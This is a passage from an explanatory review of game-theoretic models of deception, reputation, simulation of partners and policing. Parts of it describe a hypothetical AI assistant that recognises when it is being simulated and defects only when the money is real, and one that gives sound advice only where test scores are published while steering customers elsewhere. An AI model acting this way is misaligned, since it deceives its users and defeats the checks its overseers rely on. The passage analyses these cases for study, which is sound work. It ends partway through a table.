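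A deceived agent does what is best by its own preferences, given a false expectation chosen by the deceiver. An agent that prefers to defect whatever its partner does therefore can't be tricked into cooperating, so only agents willing to cooperate with someone are vulnerable. When deception fails, or when both agents are at the same level, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by those preferences.

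Heller and Mohlin call a population neutrally stable if all its types earn the same and no small group of newcomers can earn more, whatever preferences and levels the newcomers have. The theorem that covers the prisoner's dilemma has these assumptions:

- A very large population meets at random, in pairs, to play a symmetric game.
- No two different outcomes of the game give a player the same payoff, or the two players the same total.
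- Each player has a punishing action that keeps its opponent below the efficient payoff, whatever the opponent does.

A neutrally stable population then exists if and only if the efficient outcome has both players choosing the same action, a*, and

g(a*) ≤ min d(n)/q(n), taken over all levels n ≥ 2

Here g(a*) is the most a player can gain by switching to another action while its partner plays a*. The right-hand side is the effective cost of deception. If a stable population exists, everyone in it plays a* in every match and has the lowest cognitive level.

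In the donation game, a* is cooperation, defection is the punishing action and g(a*) is simply c. To see why the theorem uses the smallest ratio, suppose that higher levels have these costs and chances of success:

| Cognitive level | Cost d(n) | Chance of deceiving a level-1 agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 15% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 60% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 90% | 0.89 |

Level 3 gives the best return on deception, so the effective cost is 0.50. With b = 2 and c = 1, a level-3 newcomer among cooperators earns 1 from cooperation, gains another 0.6 on average from deception and loses 0.3 to thinking. Its total is 1.3, while everyone else earns 1, so cooperation is unstable. If c were 0.4, the newcomer would gain only 0.24 from deception, less than the 0.3 it loses to thinking.

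The benefit b doesn't appear in the condition, because a deceiver who fails can still cooperate and receive it in full. Making cooperation more valuable therefore doesn't help. Only a smaller temptation or a higher cost of deception does.

In the proof, cooperation is kept stable by a population whose members are content to cooperate with anyone who will certainly cooperate, but prefer to punish everyone else. These agents closely resemble Gauthier's conditional cooperators. A newcomer as clever as they are can't hide a preference for defecting, so they punish it. A cleverer newcomer can hide the preference, but it loses more by being clever than it gains.

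The other half of the proof rules out everything except universal cooperation. If agents of some type treat each other inefficiently, newcomers can copy their behaviour towards everyone else and cooperate among themselves, as in Robson's handshake. If two types cooperate within their own type but not with each other, whichever becomes slightly more common earns more and keeps growing. Under these assumptions, honest and dishonest types can't form the stable mixture Frank described.

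Agents at different cognitive levels can coexist in some games that break the assumption about distinct payoffs. Heller and Mohlin give an example based on rock-paper-scissors. A level-2 agent always beats a level-1 agent and gains 1, but being at level 2 lowers its payoff by 1. If nearly everyone is at level 2, they mostly draw with each other, so the higher level gains them almost nothing. The few level-1 agents lose nearly every game. All agents therefore get close to −1, the worst payoff in the game, and none can do better by changing level.

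Heller and Mohlin make several assumptions that favour deceivers. They assume that each deceiver tells a different story, so victims never learn to discount one. They also assume that the same ability serves both for deceiving and for avoiding deception, so an agent can't become harder to fool without also becoming a potential deceiver. If deception is less powerful, they expect cooperation that is already stable to remain so.

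The most important assumption, that agents see each other's preferences perfectly whenever deception fails, favours cooperation. Heller and Mohlin relaxed it by letting each agent see its partner's preferences only with some probability below 1. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, no population is then neutrally stable, even if the fitness penalty for deception is so large that nobody attempts it. A stable population must still be efficient, but cooperation no longer meets the other requirements for stability.

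This is a serious difficulty for Gauthier, whose agents are translucent, meaning that others sometimes fail to read their character. His condition compares conditional cooperators only with maximisers, while Heller and Mohlin allow newcomers with any preferences. Even so, a population with no stable state may cooperate much of the time. When deception takes too little effort for a stable state to exist, Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population cycles endlessly between naive cooperation and periods when agents at several cognitive levels coexist and often fail to cooperate.

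They also considered preferences that depend on who the partner is and on both players' actions. With such preferences, stability no longer guarantees efficiency. If agents can become hard to deceive with little loss of fitness, almost any outcome can be stable, including bad ones. A population can enforce a wasteful convention, as it can cooperation, by punishing anyone who lacks the right preferences.

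### Paying to simulate a partner

Computer programs allow a more direct kind of reading. The 2016 version of *Translucent Players* compares its model with "games with espionage", in which one player can buy imperfect information about the other's planned move. If the other player is a program with available source code, the information can be much better, because the first player can run the program and see what it does.

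*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analysed this with a trust game. Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers an AI assistant to manage them. If she accepts and the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, it takes her savings and the $50,000 profit, and Bobble gains $150,000. Alice expects it to defect and declines, so neither gains anything.

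Bobble then shares enough code for Alice to simulate the assistant for $7,000 and learn what it will do. She doesn't always pay, because there is no point in simulating an assistant that always cooperates. If she never simulated, Bobble would defect. In the resulting equilibrium, each side keeps the other indifferent between its options:

- The assistant defects 7% of the time. Simulation then saves Alice $100,000 in 7% of cases, which is exactly worth its cost.
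- Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. Defection then yields Bobble $150,000 one time in six, or $25,000 on average, exactly what cooperation yields.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. The old equilibrium, in which Alice declines, still exists, so simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it.

If the cost of simulation falls to $1,000, Alice still simulates five times in six, because this frequency depends only on what Bobble stands to gain, but the assistant's defection rate falls to 1%. Above $20,000, simulation costs too much to support cooperation. Alice's checking rate is far higher than the 3.5% that was enough in Han and colleagues' repeated game, because a cheat who deals with her only once has no later rounds to lose.

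Alice and Bobble reach these frequencies by reasoning about each other. If populations of customers and companies instead copied whichever strategies were succeeding, their frequencies would tend to cycle around these values. When few assistants defect, customers who skip the simulation earn more and become common, which makes defection profitable again.

Kovařík and colleagues proved a general version of the result. They define a generalised trust game as one in which both players would do strictly better than in any equilibrium if the second player could commit in advance to an action that the first player could see. If simulating the second player reduces the first player's payoff by a small enough amount, such a game has an equilibrium in which the first player sometimes simulates and both do strictly better than in any equilibrium without simulation. The theorem also requires that when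 the first player has several equally good responses, the second player gets the same payoff from each.

Outside such games, the ability to simulate can do harm. In one example, two people could start a business that would earn each of them 100, and one of them would protect her share with a password. If the other can easily simulate her choice of password, he can steal the money. She foresees this and refuses the partnership, so both lose out. The password she needs to hide has nothing to do with whether she is trustworthy.

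Simulation can also hurt the player who uses it. In another of their games, Alice normally gets 2 and her partner gets 1. If her partner knows that she will simulate him and respond in her own best interest, he can predict her response and choose a different action that leaves her with 1 and gives him 2.

The approach also works only if Alice simulates the program she will actually deal with, and if that program cannot tell a simulation from reality. Bobble could share false code or change it afterwards. An assistant that recognised simulations could cooperate in them and defect when the money was real, much as a trust-based defector cooperates until its partner relaxes. Even if Alice simulated every time, an assistant that recognised one simulation in six would earn Bobble $150,000 one time in six by defecting, as much on average as by cooperating.

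In the later paper *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues dropped the assumption that a simulation reveals the other player's exact action. The simulating player learns only the probability of each action the other might take. Simulation then no longer helps in some trust games. Suppose Bobble programs its assistant to defect at random 20% of the time. Alice's expected gain from trusting it is zero, so she might as well accept, but nothing offsets the cost of simulating. She would decline at any higher rate, and Bobble has no reason to choose a lower one. Simulation can still help if Alice can adjust how much she entrusts to the assistant.

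In all these games, only one player examines the other. Two conditional cooperators who simulate each other face a regress, because each must simulate the other simulating it, and so on. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) avoids this by having both programs observe a shared simulation of their meeting. That simulation usually contains another like it, but at each level there is a small chance that the nesting stops. The paper shows that this is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly. Programs that meet only once can therefore sustain cooperation as tit-for-tat does, provided that each simulation contains another with probability greater than c/b.

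## Does reputation expose hidden defection, or is it corrupted too?

Few people can simulate a company's software before they deal with it, but they can ask how it has treated others. Indirect reciprocity relies on this kind of information, since agents help those known to have helped others. Unlike tit-for-tat, it doesn't need the same two agents to meet again. For example, a seller who cheats a tourist can lose the business of everyone who hears about it.

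### How much others must know

In a model by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, which *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) sets out, cooperators help everyone except the defectors they recognise. Let k be the chance that a cooperator knows a defector's record, and x the share of cooperators. In the donation game, the average payoffs are:

π(cooperator) = x(b − c) − (1 − x)(1 − k)c

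π(defector) = x(1 − k)b

Gauthier's conditional cooperators have the same payoffs if they always recognise each other, except that they read a partner's character instead of its record. Among cooperators, a lone defector earns (1 − k)b and everyone else earns b − c. Cooperation therefore holds when

k > c/b

With b = 2 and c = 1, cooperation is stable only if cooperators know more than half of the defectors' records. If they know 80%, a lone defector earns 0.4 and the cooperators around it earn 1. Even then, cooperators earn more than defectors only when they make up over 25% of the population.

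Now suppose that a fraction f of defections reaches other agents as reports of cooperation. The share of defectors they recognise shrinks by the factor 1 − f, and the condition becomes

k(1 − f) > c/b

With 80% of records known, cooperation holds only while f is below 0.375. Lying also does harm below that threshold. At f = 0.2, cooperators must make up 56% of the population before they earn more than defectors, compared with 25% with no lying. This simplified calculation keeps f fixed however much agents could gain by lying, and it leaves out false reports that damage honest agents' reputations.

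Random errors harm the reputations of honest agents too. If a share μ of all reports is wrong, a good deed raises an agent's chance of a good reputation from μ to 1 − μ, so it earns the agent an average of (1 − 2μ)b in later help. Cooperation then requires 1 − 2μ > c/b (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016, *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*). If b = 2c, μ must be below 25%.

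Third-party information stops being more useful than personal experience at roughly the same 25% error rate. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, compared players who respond only to how a partner treated them with players who also respond to how that partner treated others, which they sometimes misread. In a population of 50 with b = 2, c = 1 and 10% misreadings, their formula implies that players who use third-party information can sustain cooperation even if any two of them have only a 3% chance of meeting again. Players who rely on their own experience need a 50% chance. At 30% misreadings, third-party information cannot sustain cooperation at all.

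### Behaving well only when watched

These conditions assume that every defection is equally likely to be discovered, but a defector can defect when it is less likely to be seen. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) models agents whose interactions are either public, and always observed, or private, and observed only with probability v. Honest agents help anyone with a good reputation in both settings, while hypocrites do so in public but always defect in private.

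Defecting in private saves c. With probability v someone sees it, and the agent then gets no help until others see it do something good. If P is the share of meetings in public, that takes 1/[P + (1 − P)v] rounds on average. Honesty is the better choice when

c < vb / [P + (1 − P)v]

The table gives the smallest v that satisfies this condition:

| Share of meetings in public | When b = 2c | When b = 5c |
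|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% |
| 80% | 44% | 17% |

Private honesty is harder to sustain when more interactions are public, because a hypocrite who gets caught can quickly restore its reputation by behaving well in front of an audience. An assistant could do this by giving sound advice on products with published test scores and steering customers on everything else. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that hypocrisy can be stable under 48 of the 256 ways of judging behaviour they examined, and honesty under only 9.

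### When opinions differ

Agents also need a rule for judging what they see, which researchers call a social norm. Under the simplest norm, agents earn a good name by helping and a bad one by refusing. This fails because a cooperator who refuses to help a known defector loses its own good name. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for norms that avoid this problem and found eight that keep cooperation stable, now known as the "leading eight". Under all of them, an agent with a good name can refuse to help someone with a bad name without losing its own. But they assumed that everyone always agrees on who has a good name.

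In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) let each agent form its own opinions of the others. In a population of 50 with b = 5 and c = 1, each agent saw 90% of what others did and misread 5% of what it saw. Each of the eight norms competed against unconditional cooperation and constant defection. Four were in use less than 1% of the time. A fifth norm was in use half the time, but its followers came to regard everyone as bad and helped nobody. The most successful norm, Consistent Standing, was in use 89% of the time, but even when it was common, agents rarely cooperated in more than 65% of their meetings.

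An error rate of 5% is far below the 40% that the formula 1 − 2μ > c/b allows when b = 5c, but the formula does not account for how disagreements spread. Suppose one agent wrongly thinks that Ann is bad and refuses to help her. It considers the refusal justified, but the others see it turn away a good person and judge it bad. Under a strict norm called Stern Judging, which also condemns anyone who helps a bad person, such disagreements multiply until opinions are random. Agents who follow the norm then regard half of the cooperators and half of the constant defectors as good.

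Forgiveness doesn't solve the problem because, according to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, agents who sometimes overlook a bad act create new disagreements and give defectors more to exploit. Keeping a score works better. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, agents add a point for each good act and remove one for each bad act, so a single misread act rarely changes their overall opinion of someone. With this scoring, three of the eight norms produced about 85% cooperation even when agents misread one act in ten. People may already judge each other this way, since the experiment in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* suggests that they revise their opinions gradually.

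A shared public record removes disagreements about reputation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) identifies every norm that is stable under such a record when agents make mistakes in acting or judging. This result supports public ratings over private impressions, as long as whoever supplies the ratings is trying to be accurate.

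### Gossip that lies

Without a public record, agents can align their opinions of one another by talking. Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, found that cooperation needs a lot of gossip, although dividing the population into groups limits the harm done when gossip is passed on incorrectly. But *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* notes that almost all models and experiments assume that gossip is honest.

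Számadó and colleagues dropped this assumption. In their simulations, 100 agents ask each other about third parties and adopt whatever opinion they hear. An agent may report honestly, call everyone good, call everyone bad, or always say the opposite of what it thinks. At the start, 80% of agents were honest gossips and 80% cooperated with those they considered good. The team ran 1,700 simulations under each of four norms, with b between 1 and 5 and c = 1. Cooperation survived in 96 runs under the most lenient norm, in 89 and 2 runs under two others, and in none under Stern Judging. Starting with 90% instead of 80% raised the highest count only to 107 runs.

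In this model, agents who lie about others earn as much as those who don't, so the share of liars drifts. With equal numbers of agents using each of the four ways of reporting, half of all reports are false and a good reputation carries no information. The initial amount of lying does not explain the collapse. If the other 20% of agents chose their way of reporting at random, only about one report in ten was false at first, which is tolerable for b = 2 by the formula above. The collapse therefore shows that honest gossip needs some support of its own, but not that a fixed minority of liars is enough to destroy cooperation.

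The listeners in this model are also unusual in believing everything they hear. Schmid and colleagues describe two earlier simulations in which players could lie about themselves or others and tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable. Ignoring it protects players from lies but leaves them only their own experience, which is of little use against a seller they meet once.

Sceptical listeners can still be fooled. *Manipulative communication in humans and machines*, from the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics, describes a simulation in which agents gossip about each other's honesty and compare each claim with what they already know. Constant liars often gained excellent reputations. Flattering others reliably helped, especially when the others were also dishonest and praised the flatterer in their own lies. Praising oneself to highly respected agents was riskier but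 sometimes worked even better, because those agents passed the praise on and others believed them. The most honest agent could seem dishonest because its statements contradicted what the group believed.

*Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* takes its title from the result of an experiment with people. Many earlier experiments gave participants no reason to lie, so they probably overstate how much gossip helps cooperation when speakers can gain by lying.

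Language models can take reputation into account when deciding whether to cooperate. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents built on these models play a donation game with changing partners. An agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 cooperated because defecting would gain it 1 immediately but reduce its later payoffs from 5 to 0 per round. This reason for cooperating disappears when nobody can report on the agent.

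### Ratings and reviews on platforms

Online platforms replace gossip with ratings that everyone can see. This prevents private disagreements about reputation, but a false rating reaches every customer. *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings* (Smit and Santos, 2026) models a platform whose customers sometimes give undeserved bad ratings to providers from a marginalised group. It cites field studies of discrimination on such platforms, including one in which Airbnb hosts accepted guests with Black-sounding names 16% less often.

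The model has 40 providers, half of them from the marginalised group. The platform shows each customer a list of providers and can guarantee that some have good ratings. The customer picks one, usually favouring good ratings, and then rates the work. Each job gives the provider a payoff of 1.2, minus 1 if they do it well. Providers copy members of their own group who are more successful.

In one comparison, customers wrongly gave bad ratings to 30% of the good work by marginalised providers. When the platform guaranteed that five of the ten providers on the list had good ratings, the dominant group mostly worked hard and the marginalised group mostly didn't. When all ten had good ratings, both groups worked hard.

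A rough calculation explains the difference. A hard-working provider earns 0.2 a job and a careless one 1.2, so hard work is worthwhile only if a bad rating drives away more than 83% of a provider's customers. For a marginalised provider, whose good work gets a bad rating 30% of the time, the threshold is about 88%. If a bad rating drives away between 83% and 88% of customers, only the dominant group has a reason to work hard. The marginalised providers then do worse work, which makes the biased ratings look accurate.

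Showing more well-rated providers always improved customers' service. Beyond a certain point, it also widened the earnings gap between the groups, because marginalised providers with undeserved bad ratings disappeared from the list. A platform that treats all providers alike must therefore trade off fairness against service quality.

Smit and Santos found that changing who appears in search results largely removes this trade-off. In their simulations with 20 providers on each list, the fairest number of places to reserve for well-rated marginalised providers rose from 3 when the bias was 15% to 9 when it was 50%. Reserving places barely affected customers, because these providers worked just as hard as the ones they replaced. The exception was when a platform reserved a great many places despite little bias. Providers from the dominant group then appeared almost as often after bad work as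 after good, so they had less reason to make an effort.

The platform doesn't need to know the exact bias. When the true bias was 35% and the platform could only place it within a range 70 percentage points wide, reserving places still gave a better worst-case result than reserving none. These results only cover good work that looks bad. The model assumes that bad work never gets a good rating and that sellers can't buy reviews.

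Deceivers can corrupt reputation on real platforms. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared hotel reviews on Expedia, where only paying guests could post, with those on TripAdvisor, where anyone could. Compared with Expedia, TripAdvisor had more favourable reviews of hotels with more to gain from faking, and more unfavourable reviews of their neighbours. Requiring a booking raises d, the cost of deceiving, because a faker has to pay for a room.

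*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed Amazon products whose sellers had bought reviews through Facebook groups. Ratings rose briefly, and the manipulation had a large effect on sales. When the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for new products. Honest buyers exposed the bad products, but only after they had paid for them. New products are also easier to promote this way because they have fewer reviews. Raising an average from 3 stars to 4.5 takes three five-star fakes for every honest review, so a product with ten honest reviews needs 30 fakes and one with a thousand needs 3,000.

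Fake reviews cost less to produce when software writes them. In *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (2017), Yao, Viswanath and colleagues found that people could not reliably tell restaurant reviews written by a neural network from real ones, and rated the two about equally useful. That network was primitive by today's standards. Platforms can no longer expect readers to spot fakes by their style, so they depend more on proof of purchase, which better writing does not help to forge.

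### Press coverage of AI makers

Customers may be unable to judge whether an AI product is safe even after using it, so their ratings are weak evidence of its safety. Journalists can investigate on their behalf. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models this with a population of users and a population of AI makers. A user can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow one of two news outlets. The good outlet investigates and is usually right, but following it involves a deduction from the user's payoff. The bad outlet has no such deduction, but is no more accurate than chance.

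In the main settings, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The maker gains 0.4 from each adoption and gives up 0.1 to make a product safe. The good outlet is right 90% of the time and lowers its followers' payoffs by 0.1.

If every user followed an outlet with accuracy a, a safe product would find a user with probability a and an unsafe one with probability 1 − a. Safety would then be worthwhile for the maker when

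(2a − 1) × 0.4 > 0.1

so the outlet must be right more than 62.5% of the time. This is the earlier condition 1 − 2μ > c/b, with news errors in place of wrong reports. If safety took 0.2 from the maker instead of 0.1, the outlet would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

Enough users must also follow the outlet. At 90% accuracy, makers benefit from safety only if at least 31% of users follow it. But following it is the best choice for users only when between 41% and 82% of products are safe. If fewer are safe, users do better by adopting nothing, and if more are safe, by adopting everything. The population therefore cycles much as it does with tit-for-tat. Good reporting makes products safer, so users stop following it. Makers then make less safe products, and the reporting becomes valuable again.

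In the simulations, cooperation broke down when safety reduced the maker's payoff by more than about 0.25 or the good outlet reduced the user's payoff by more than about 0.35. The payoffs suggest a lower limit for the user, because above 0.21 a user always does better by adopting everything or adopting nothing. The 0.35 limit may therefore depend on how the simulations update strategies.

Universal defection is also stable whenever safety lowers the maker's payoff. When Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the replicator equation from more than a million starting mixtures of strategies, 38.6% ended in universal defection. Finite populations escaped it because some agents occasionally tried another strategy.

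The model may overstate how useful the press is. Its good outlet makes random mistakes but has no bias, and developers cannot influence what it publishes. If developers could feed it flattering stories, they would face the same choice as sellers of bad products, between doing better work and buying a better reputation. The model also leaves out legal penalties on developers.

### Whether deception falls or moves

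The strongest argument for reputation is that one partner's discovery of deception can warn many others. In Han and colleagues' trust model, a deceiver who is caught can start again with a new partner. A shared record prevents this. It also gives sellers a reason to be honest even if they never meet the same customer twice, which personal experience alone cannot do.

But an agent's reputation depends on what the people who report on it can see. If they see only part of its conduct, it can defect in the rest, as Ohtsuki and colleagues' hypocrites do. If they are willing to lie, it can bribe or flatter them into giving good reports. The agent may also care more about its reputation with a different audience. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, found that under a range of realistic conditions, reputation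 within a smaller group undermines reputation in the larger one. A shop assistant that must please its sponsors as well as its customers may be in this position.

Reputation should therefore work best against defection that victims notice afterwards, such as a dirty room or a parcel that never arrives. It is weaker against the kind of steering in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, which only 22.3% of readers noticed. If only those who noticed could warn others, and each new customer heard from one past customer, k would be 0.22, less than half of what cooperation requires when b = 2c. A platform that counted complaints across thousands of customers could do much better, provided that honest assistants drew clearly fewer complaints.

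Better conduct and better faking would both raise ratings, so a direct test would measure hidden conduct by other means. A platform could introduce ratings, or a proof-of-purchase rule, in randomly chosen product categories, and send trained buyers to all categories to check what ordinary customers cannot see. If hidden quality rose along with the ratings, reputation would be exposing defection. If only the visible features improved, sellers would have moved their cheating to features that nobody rates. The platform could also estimate f by comparing the buyers' findings with the published reviews, then repeat the test where sales are worth more to see whether f stays below its limit when sellers have more reason to lie.

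## Can investigators and punishment hold deception down?

Ratings record only what customers notice. Investigators can look for deception that customers miss and punish it, but investigating takes effort, so honest agents who leave the work to others keep more of their payoff. Investigators can therefore die out while deceivers remain.

### Interrogators in a game about sharing knowledge

*The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) treats shared knowledge as a public good. Groups of five, drawn from 100 agents, play a game in which each can contribute 1 to a pool. The pool is tripled and split equally among the players, so if all contribute, each gains 2. Contributing stands for sharing accurate information. Open defectors take their share and contribute nothing. Deceivers do the same but pass off false information as true. Loners stay out of the game and earn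 0.3.

Cooperators contribute and pay a small tax for policing. Peer-punishers lose 0.7 for each open defector they punish, and the defector also loses 0.7. Pool-punishers inflict the same punishment but give up 0.7 in advance in every game, whether or not anyone defects. Neither kind punishes deceivers, because deceivers look like cooperators. Interrogators ignore open defectors. They lose 0.5 for each cooperator or deceiver they question, and another 0.5 for each deceiver they catch and punish. Hybrids punish open defectors and also interrogate to find and punish deceivers.

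The average cost of deceiving is

d = (0.5 × n × s + 0.4 × i) × 4/99

where n is the number of agents to fool, s the share of open defectors in the population and i the number of interrogators. The first term is the mental effort of lying, which grows as open defection makes everyone more suspicious. The second is the punishment of 0.8 multiplied by the chance of 0.5 that an interrogator catches the deceiver. The factor 4/99 converts totals for the population into averages for a group of five. The effort term is open to dispute, since on one theory that Sarkadi reviews, lying takes no extra effort.

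With no open defectors and five interrogators, d is only 0.08, while a deceiver saves the whole contribution of 1. More than 60 of the 100 agents would have to interrogate before deceiving became unprofitable.

The team ran six versions of the game, each with a different set of strategies. Every simulation began with only open defectors and lasted 100,000 games. The table shows average shares over 1,000 simulations (loners make up the rest). Under strong learning, agents always copy a higher earner.

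| Deceivers present? | Who does the policing | Cooperative strategies, strong learning | Free-riders, strong learning | Cooperative strategies, weaker learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Peer- and pool-punishers | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Yes | Peer- and pool-punishers | 20% | 62% | 19% |
| Yes | Pool-punishers and interrogators | 19% | 59% | 19% |
| Yes | Peer-punishers and interrogators | 20% | 60% | 20% |
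| Yes | Pool-hybrids | 13% | 60% | 14% |
| Yes | Peer-hybrids | 77% | 16% | 28% |

Deceivers wrecked cooperation that ordinary punishment had secured almost completely. Adding interrogators did not repair it, and only peer-hybrids under strong learning did.

The payoff formulas show why separate police forces fail. Suppose that everyone uses one kind of policing and a single free-rider arrives:

| Everyone else | What they earn | What an open defector earns | What a deceiver earns |
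|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-punishers | 2 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Interrogators | 2 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Peer-hybrids | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Pool-hybrids | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Deceivers invade a population of peer-punishers, and open defectors invade a population of interrogators. Peer-hybrids, who both question and punish, keep out both. When everyone is a peer-hybrid, there is nobody to question or punish, so policing doesn't reduce their payoff.

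The comparison by Sarkadi and colleagues is narrower than their conclusion that decentralised, case-by-case regulation works where a central institution fails. Pool-hybrids also question deceivers case by case. They fail because a fixed tax of 0.7 in every game leaves them with less than even a deceiver, and much less than an ordinary cooperator, who would earn 1.98 among them. A central agency that charged only for the cases it handled would do as well as the peer-hybrids. The earlier model that the team built on also allowed punishers to penalise people who would not fund the pool, but the team replaced this with the fixed tax.

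The peer-hybrids' success is also more fragile than you would expect from the 77% figure. A lone cooperator among 99 hybrids loses 0.0202 to the tax. Each hybrid loses the same amount on average by questioning it, because the tax and the cost of questioning one agent are both set at 0.5. The hybrid's only advantage is the 0.0002 it gets back as its share of the tax. With two cooperators, the hybrids do twice as much questioning, and the cooperators do better than them by 0.02. Cooperators then spread, and free-riders spread after them.

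Under strong learning, the hybrids' tiny advantage is enough to protect them, because no hybrid ever copies the lone cooperator. The weaker setting is s = 1,000. If s works like β in the Fermi rule, that is still extremely strong compared with other models, and an agent almost always copies someone who earns 0.01 more. But an advantage of 0.0002 has little effect, so a hybrid copies the lone cooperator before it disappears about 45% of the time. That would explain the drop from 77% to 28%. The formulas also imply that with a tax of 0.49 instead of 0.5, the cooperator would have the advantage, and hybrids would be unsafe even under strong learning. The result looks more like the effect of a near-tie between two parameters than what Sarkadi and colleagues take it to be, a sign that agents must learn quickly to identify and punish deceivers.

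Harsher punishment made deceivers rarer wherever interrogators or hybrids could inflict it, but it increased cooperation only in the games with hybrids. Moderate increases in punishment raised cooperation considerably with peer-hybrids, whereas with pool-hybrids the punishment had to exceed 800, a thousand times its default, before cooperation began to rise. Raising the tax increased deception when nobody could catch deceivers, and strengthened the peer-hybrids when they could catch them.

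These measures fail against sufficiently skilled deceivers. If a deceiver's communicative skill is perfect, d is zero and deception is stable even against peer-hybrids. By the formulas above, a deceiver could invade a population of peer-hybrids once its skill reached about 0.68, not far above the default of 0.5.

### Deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators

Sarkadi and Lewis (2024), in *The Triangles of Dishonesty*, modelled a simpler contest between deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators, who are honest themselves and pay to verify what others tell them. Song and colleagues use a version called Deceiver's Game X. Let G be the gain from deceiving a truth-teller, d the cost of deceiving and ε the cost of investigating. Without any penalty for exposure, the row strategy's payoffs are:

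| | Against a deceiver | Against a truth-teller | Against an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 0 | G − d | ε − d |
| Truth-teller | d − G | 0 | ε |
| Investigator | d − ε | −ε | 0 |

These payoffs measure the difference between an agent's outcome and its partner's, so one agent's gain is always the other's loss. A truth-teller that meets an investigator gains ε, even though its own outcome hasn't changed, because the investigator loses ε by making a needless check.

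With G = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the outcome depends on d:

| d | Deceiver against truth-teller | Deceiver against investigator | Truth-teller against investigator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.40 | +0.15 | +0.25 | Deceivers beat both rivals |
| 0.4 | +0.10 | −0.15 | +0.25 | Each strategy beats one and loses to another |
| 0.6 | −0.10 | −0.35 | +0.25 | Truth-tellers beat both rivals |

At d = 0.4, deceivers displace truth-tellers, investigators displace deceivers, and truth-tellers displace investigators because they skip the checking. All three earn the same at 50% deceivers, 30% truth-tellers and 20% investigators. Under the replicator equation, the population circles this point without settling on it. (*Costly hide and seek pays* found a similar cycle without investigators.)

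For any d between ε and G, the balance is

deceivers ε/G, truth-tellers (d − ε)/G, investigators (G − d)/G

The deceivers' share doesn't depend on d. Raising d from 0.3 to 0.45 leaves them at 50%, while investigators fall from 40% to 10% and truth-tellers replace them. Because deception is then less rewarding, fewer investigators are needed to keep it in check. Halving the cost of investigating, however, halves the number of deceivers. Within this range, spending money to make investigation cheaper therefore reduces deception, but spending it to make deception harder doesn't unless it raises d to 0.5, where deceivers no longer gain anything from truth-tellers.

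### Beating others or doing well

According to Song and colleagues, Sarkadi and Lewis found that deception is evolutionarily stable when agents care about doing better than others, but not when they care only about their own payoff. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a small group using another strategy cannot displace it. In the table above, deception is evolutionarily stable at d = 0.1, and no strategy is at d = 0.4.

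In the donation game, an agent's aim strongly affects when it deceives. With b = 2 and c = 1, an agent that deceives a trusting cooperator earns 2 − d, while cooperating would earn it 1. If it cares only about its own payoff, deceiving is worthwhile when d is below 1. If it cares about its lead over the other player, deceiving is worthwhile when d is below 3, because deception gives it a lead of 3 − d and mutual cooperation gives it none. At d = 2.5, the deceiver earns −0.5, which is less than it would get by not playing but more than its victim's −1.

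Mutual cooperation has no value for such agents, since two cooperators do equally well, and so do two defectors. For the same reason, the average payoff is zero in every mixture, including one where everybody tells the truth, so Deceiver's Game X cannot be used to measure how deception affects a society's welfare.

Whether deceivers care about their own payoff or their payoff relative to an opponent's depends on the contest. A shop that steers a customer wants her money but does not otherwise care whether she ends up poorer, so only its own payoff counts. Two sellers competing for the same customer, or two candidates for one office, are closer to the relative version, where a penalty has to outweigh the deceiver's own gain plus the harm done to the rival.

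### Adding agents who never change

In the cycle, truth-tellers multiply until deceivers exploit them, and investigators disappear when there is little deception left to find. Song and colleagues asked what happens if some agents never change strategy. These agents represent AI systems deployed to counter deception, such as automated fact-checkers. They simulated 900 agents on three kinds of network: a square lattice (where each agent has four neighbours), a scale-free network (where a few agents have very many contacts), and a fully connected population. They set d to 0.4 and imposed no penalty for exposure.

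Fixed truth-tellers increased deception among the other agents, and fixed investigators increased truth-telling. In both cases, the reported effect peaked at an intermediate number of fixed agents:

| Network | Most deception with fixed truth-tellers | Most truth-telling with fixed investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 85.1%, with 13% of agents fixed | 66.0%, with 29% fixed |
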